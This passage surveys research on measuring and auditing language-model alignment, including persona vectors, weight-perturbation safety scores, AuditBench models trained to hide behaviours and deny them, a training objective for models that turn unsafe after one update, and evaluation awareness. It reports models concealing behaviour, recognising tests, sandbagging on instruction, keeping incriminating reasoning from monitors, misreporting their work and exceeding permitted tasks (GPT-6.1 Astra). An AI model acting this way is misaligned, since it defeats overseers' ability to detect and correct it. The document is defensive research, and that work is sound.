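Persona vectors apply the difference between averages to character traits. Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied basins in the weights, introduced them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The developer prompts the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracts the second average activation from the first. To follow the trait through fine-tuning, the developer can scale this vector to length 1, call it v̂, and calculate

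shift = v̂ · (mean activation after training − mean activation before)

A positive shift suggests that training has strengthened the trait. This measure might detect emergent misalignment, which refusal tests can miss. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. The paper suggests this is because fine-tuning may add nearly the same vector to the activations on every prompt, which would have the same effect as steering the model along that vector. A shift common to all prompts cancels out when researchers compare refusal directions, but the formula above detects it.

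The method assumes that a vector taken before training still represents the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers took a sycophancy vector from one model after 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining, about 0.2% of its total. Applying it to a different model, the finished base version of Apertus-8B, raised a judge's sycophancy score by 4.7 points. But this experiment involved no fine-tuning, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, does not establish whether its map of traits survives fine-tuning. In one case from the audit, the usual procedure failed to extract a vector but one taken from a related model worked, so a failed extraction doesn't mean the model lacks the trait.

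A persona vector may also measure something besides the trait it is named for. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested steering with persona vectors as a way to limit how much of an unwanted trait a model learns during fine-tuning. The steering also changed results on safety benchmarks, mostly for the better, though not for sycophancy in a Llama model. The researchers conclude that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, though they ran each setting only once. If they are right, a shift along a "sycophancy" vector could partly reflect a change in how readily the model refuses.

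### How safety survives changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measure safety by disturbing a model's weights. They move the weights in a random direction, send the altered model 80 requests from AdvBench and count an answer as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase. Their VISAGE score is

VISAGE = average of (100 − S(α)) for α between −0.5 and 0.5, where S(α) < 100

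S(α) is the percentage of requests the model answers after its weights are shifted by α, measured relative to the size of each layer's weights. The result is averaged over three random directions. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.32, so it answered about 15% of the requests on average across the points counted.

The condition S(α) < 100 leaves out every point at which the model has lost all its refusals. Suppose one model refuses everything up to a distance of 0.1 from its original weights and nothing beyond that, while another does the same up to 0.4. Both score 100, but without the condition they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe the score as the average depth of the safe region and suggest measuring its width separately. The width would matter more to someone who wants to know how far a model's weights can change before it stops refusing.

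They propose VISAGE as a way to estimate the risk of fine-tuning in advance, and tested this on two models:

| Model | VISAGE | AdvBench requests answered originally | After 10 harmful examples | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE score stayed slightly safer after fine-tuning, but safety collapsed in both. A 12-point difference in VISAGE corresponded to a safety gap of 4 points after 10 examples and about 1 point after 100. With only two models, a metric has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck, and the compliance rate before fine-tuning also ranks them correctly. The paper also reports Vicuna's score inconsistently, as 73.26 here and 77.37 elsewhere.

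Random moves also may not predict the effects of training. Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path that fine-tuning takes. In the later experiments on weight basins, a very short move in the most damaging direction destroyed all the measured abilities. The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt. Removing it cut the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.11 to 20.78, so a team needs to calculate the score with the prompt its product will use.

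### Per-Channel Reduction and its three failure modes

Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the share of flipped refusals that separate grids prevent at the most sensitive layer. It helps a team choose a repair for a compressed cache. In Mistral-7B, separate grids cut the flip rate at that layer from 34.2% to 7.9% on the study's own 63-prompt set, a PCR of 76.9%.

Xu and colleagues use PCR to distinguish three ways compression can damage refusals. In outlier-crushes-safety, a few channels with very large ranges make the shared grid too coarse for the small-range channels that refusals depend on. In outlier-as-safety, refusals depend on the large-range channels themselves, so separate grids hardly help. In multi-layer dilution, the damage is spread over many layers, so repairing one layer isn't enough.

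A formula for rounding error shows the difference between the first two:

PCR for squared error = 1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²

R_c is a channel's range and R is the largest range in the layer. If R is 140, separate grids remove more than 99.9% of the squared rounding error in refusal channels with ranges of 2, but only about 10% in refusal channels with ranges of 133. The formula concerns rounding error and the measured PCR concerns lost refusals, so the two needn't match.

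None of the 11 models had a PCR that clearly indicated outlier-as-safety. The recommended treatment for that mode applies when PCR is below 30%, and the lowest measured value was 50%. PCR also doesn't determine the treatment by itself. Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-9B all had values between 50% and 56%, but the researchers recommended 16-bit precision for the first two layers of Qwen and the first 15 layers of Phi, and finer grids throughout for Yi.

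The paper calculates PCR on small calibration sets, usually of 20 prompts, and compares it with the value on up to 200 new AdvBench requests. Phi's PCR barely changed, from 67% to 69%, while Yi's rose from 50% to 90%. The paper counts the prediction as correct for all ten models. Mixtral's prediction counts as correct because its two values, 40% and 89%, both exceed 30%. Every value in the comparison exceeds 30%, so always predicting that separate grids would help, without any calibration, would have been equally accurate.

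A better test used OLMo-2-7B, from a model family the researchers had not used to develop the method. Its PCR of 100% indicated that finer grids would help, and they recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals.

Twenty prompts are often too few for a stable estimate. When the researchers repeatedly drew sets of 20 requests, the middle 90% of Mistral-7B's estimates ran from 0% to 100%, although the median of 66.7% was close to the full-sample value of 64.4%. For Gemma-2-9B, 95.8% of the sets contained no flipped refusals under the shared grid, so the ratio would have required dividing by zero. PCR can be calculated only when some refusals flip, and it doesn't measure how many are lost overall. Gemma has a PCR of 100%, yet it lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one. The team would still need an ordinary refusal test to decide which version to release.

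### Checking an internal score against behaviour

To validate a direction as a measure of damage in compressed models, it isn't enough to show that it can cause refusals in the original model. Researchers would need to calculate the score for many changed models and fix a cutoff before testing how those models behave. The models should include some that lost refusals but kept their quality, some that became too cautious, and some that changed by a similar amount without becoming less safe. Without the last group, researchers could mistake a score that responds to any disturbance for a measure of safety.

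The final test should use model families and kinds of compression that were not used to choose the score or its cutoff. It also needs far more dangerous cases than the ten used for the index of refusal wording. Raising the lower end of the Wilson interval from 72% to 95% would require testing 73 dangerous models and detecting all of them.

The score should also predict something that a refusal test can't measure. AdvBench takes little work to run, because it has only 520 requests and a classifier can label the answers, so an internal score that only predicts the AdvBench refusal rate saves little effort. To test AQI, researchers could take 20 models that all refuse 99% of AdvBench's requests, calculate their scores, and attack them with new jailbreaks. If the models with low scores failed much more often, AQI would provide information that the refusal test doesn't.

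Until a score has passed such a test, a team can use it to decide what to examine more closely. If the compressed model's projections on harmful prompts have moved much closer to those on harmless prompts, the team should read more of its answers to harmful prompts. If the projections look normal, the team should still test the model with just as many harmful requests.

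## Auditing for behaviour that fixed tests miss

Suppose the compressed model refuses every request in AdvBench and answers every harmless lookalike. The team knows how the model responds to those prompts and roughly how it would respond to similar ones, but little about behaviour that depends on something the prompts don't contain. If the model misbehaves only when a user mentions a certain employer, testing it on even a very long list of harmful requests would probably not reveal this.

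An audit searches for behaviour that fixed tests miss. The auditor talks to the model, guesses what might be wrong and chooses the next prompt to check the guess. To measure how well audits work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they create "model organisms" by training the behaviour in.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Others invent citations about AI safety, or quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two methods of implanting it and two methods of training the model not to admit it.

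The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. At first, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The researchers then collected confessions, had another model rewrite them without the admission, and trained on the rewritten versions. In half of the models they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, which cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

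The auditor was an investigator agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that worked alone with a set of tools. It could always write system prompts and hold conversations. After generating 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten matched the implanted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
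|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening is supplied, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

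The first three tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. On its own, the agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the audits where it was available. Other tools led the agent to follow false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. Agents given Petri's transcripts spent less time questioning the model themselves.

The 58% also depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, probably because they reproduced text similar to those documents. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse. The average success rate for these models was 22.2%.

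Tools that read a model's internals gave similarly mixed results. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into components that people can interpret. For one model that argued against AI regulation, it listed components related to AI governance, and the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 without the tool. But on models given the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average.

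Repeating an audit helps only with behaviours that the agent sometimes finds. Using ordinary chat, the agent detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but deference to mistaken users in only 17. It rarely detected the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to claim to be one. When it made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up.

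The scoring is generous, since nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. Wrong guesses matter more outside a benchmark, where an auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. It would help to run the agent on some unmodified models and count how often it reports a specific problem, because that would show how much to trust its reports.

### Auditing with the original model

An auditor who has the original model can also look for what changed. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two ways of doing this on AuditBench. One subtracts the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's and splits each matrix of differences into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

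ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

It keeps only the largest part, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the implanted behaviour there. This might also remove much of the effect of training the model not to confess, if that training made smaller or more scattered changes.

Their other method, adversarial decoding, uses logits. Like Diff Mining, it looks for tokens that are more likely under the fine-tuned model than under the original, but it exaggerates the difference while the model writes. For example, a word with a probability of 0.1% in the fine-tuned model and 0.01% in the original would hardly ever appear in ordinary answers. Multiplying its weight by this tenfold ratio twice raises it from 0.001 to 0.1, while a word equally likely in both models keeps its weight. If the original isn't available, a model prompted to behave safely can replace it.

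Keeping the largest part of the weight difference worked substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding performed about as well. Naphade and colleagues conclude that comparing models is an effective way to audit behaviour, which is too broad because one of their two methods barely helped on half of the benchmark.

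*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training the model as a test. The auditor fine-tunes 3–25% of the parameters on a suspected behaviour, which brings out the behaviour more strongly in a model that already has it than in one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3-14B model they came from. If the auditor trains too many parameters, the difference disappears, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour. The method is also better for checking a suspected behaviour than for discovering an unknown one, because the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first.

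### How realistic implanted behaviours are

Success rates on AuditBench may overstate how often auditors would find misalignment in the models that developers release. AuditBench's models were deliberately trained to have a narrow behaviour, which ordinary training doesn't do. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that misalignment which arises diffusely may be harder to find, and there is good reason to think so, since narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces in activations.

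Implanting a behaviour can also make an audit harder by damaging the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small Gemma models that another group had trained to follow hidden rules for decisions such as when to buy a car. They scored 85.7% as high as the original Gemma on MT-Bench and 46.7% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them with direct preference optimization repaired much of the damage. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, then improved most at recovering the rules in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

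In 19 models from another collection, the logit lens also did better on models with higher MMLU scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76. These correlations are between models that were trained differently, so general ability may not be what made the rules readable. Still, a tool that fails on a damaged model organism might work on a healthy model. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether their own models had lost the ability to follow instructions.

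Tests on naturally occurring problems would be more convincing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* includes some such tests on open models. Researchers could also take a fault that developers found in an ordinary model after release and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it.

### One training step away

The models in AuditBench already show the behaviour if the auditor finds the right prompt. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied models whose problem appears only after the next update, so no prompt can reveal it beforehand.

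One paper defines static alignment and robustness using a set O of forbidden pairs, each a prompt and an answer the model must not give, and a dataset V used to update the model. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It is robust to V if it still gives none after a single step of gradient descent on V, whatever the step size. The paper proves that, for any non-empty O and V that meet some technical conditions, static alignment doesn't guarantee robustness. It also proves that no black-box test, which sees only the model's inputs and outputs, can establish robustness, even with unlimited queries.

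The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. If a network ends in two linear layers, W₁ and then W₂, any invertible matrix A gives

W₂W₁x = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x

Both versions give identical answers to every prompt, but they learn differently. In the simplest case, the output is w₂ · w₁ · x. One model has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the second has w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, so both return x. Each then takes one training step on the example x = 1 with a target of 0.9, using squared loss and a step size of 0.1. The first model's weights both become 0.99, and it returns 0.98x. The second model's w₁ falls by 0.1 to zero, and it returns 0 for every input.

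The full theorem assumes a network that outputs a single number, squared loss, at least two hidden units between the final layers, and an update that changes only those layers. The model must make some error on V. The error-weighted average of V's examples must not be at right angles to the forbidden prompt in the network's internal representation, and the two must not point along the same line after W₁. Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other loss functions. In a further theorem, the number of forbidden answers that one step can release grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

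The matrix A depends on V, the step size and the forbidden answers, so the theorem provides a bad twin for each update, not one model that fails after all of them. The definition of robustness is also very strict because it covers every step size. In the example, the first model would also return 0 if the step were 100 times as large, so it isn't robust if 0 is a forbidden answer. The twin is more worrying because it fails at an ordinary step size.

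Bakman and colleagues then built fragile versions of two chat models, using a different method from the proof. They trained each model to minimise

L(θ; good answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); bad answers)

Here θ stands for the current weights and η for the step size. The first term keeps the model well behaved now. The second rewards bad behaviour after one step on harmless data, for which they used 32 examples from Alpaca. These are the shares of answers to AdvBench requests that Llama Guard 3 judged safe:

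| One update on | Llama-3.2-3B | Fragile Llama | Mistral-7B | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one, so a team would have had no reason to prefer the ordinary model. The method also worked for honesty and privacy. One update step on the same Alpaca examples cut the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9% to 6.2%, and made both fragile models reveal information they had previously withheld completely. In a later summary, Bakman and colleagues report that the failure persists through hundreds of update steps.

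The trigger did much less damage when the single step used GSM8K's mathematics problems instead of general instructions. At a step size of 0.00001, a tenth of the table's, the researchers couldn't produce a working fragile model. The paper also claims that larger models can hide more, but the experiment used a single 3-billion-parameter model and varied only the size of the added LoRA matrices. Because the fragile models don't exactly match the ordinary ones, a broad enough black-box test might tell them apart.

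These results don't show that ordinary training produces such models. The unmodified models changed little after one step. One of the researchers writes in *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the work, that harmless training is unlikely to create them. The realistic danger is a model that someone has sabotaged before sharing it. The fragile models fail openly after the update, so a team that fine-tunes a downloaded model can catch the problem by testing the fine-tuned version. The team can't rely on the safety results published for the original model, which is also true when ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals.

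### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, points out that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

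Recognising tests can greatly lower a model's measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the measured rate is 2.8%, although users would see 10%. A newer model with the same two rates that recognises 95% of the prompts would have a measured rate of about 1.5%, roughly half as high, although users would still see 10%.

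Researchers can look for this awareness in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In all six models studied, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7, meaning the classifier would rank a random test prompt above a random prompt of the other kind more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier may partly be detecting the different style of test prompts, and the result doesn't establish that the models act on the difference.

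Changing a model's activations provides better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes an experiment from Anthropic's system card, the safety report it published with the model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness, Claude Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse. Other results changed little. Some of the increase could come from disturbing the activations, but the experiment suggests that the ordinary tests slightly underestimated misuse.

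A model's statements about being tested may be a poor guide to its awareness or behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are in a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Even so, one frontier model stated that it was being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment.

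This is less of a problem for the team with the compressed model, because the team is comparing that model with the original, which probably recognises the same prompts as tests. Compression could still change how often the model recognises a test, so the team should also test with some real requests from its product.

### How developers assess alignment

The largest developers combine several kinds of evidence. One of Anthropic's system cards lists reports from staff who tried the model, automated monitoring of its use inside the company, a review of the training data and an automated behavioural audit. The audit gives separate results for cooperating with misuse, misleading users, taking harmful actions unprompted and being needlessly uncooperative.

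Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, calls it the company's most aligned model so far on this audit. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from a month earlier, reported a more mixed result. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. It also showed significant awareness of being evaluated, which it did not always state.

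Outside readers have questioned how much such assessments can establish. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may agree only because they share assumptions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a new set of alignment tests for respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

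According to the same overview, OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to underperform on a test without getting caught, Astra could do it. If the monitor in the simulation relied partly on written reasoning, some of the fall in flags could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. People could help separate the two explanations by examining a random sample of unflagged actions from both models.

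OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also measures how often the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the card, puts Sol's rate at 97.6% on a test that tempted the model to misbehave. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which tests it had constructed after training and to add that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

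### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests can also stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* story, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

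Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved by other measures: it was more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. A team that judged the model only by how many tasks it completed would have had good reason to release it.

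The news reports don't give the test scores or the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier release would have passed. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the base model, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the training situations closely resemble those in the tests, OpenAI will need new tests to find out whether the model has become more honest in general.
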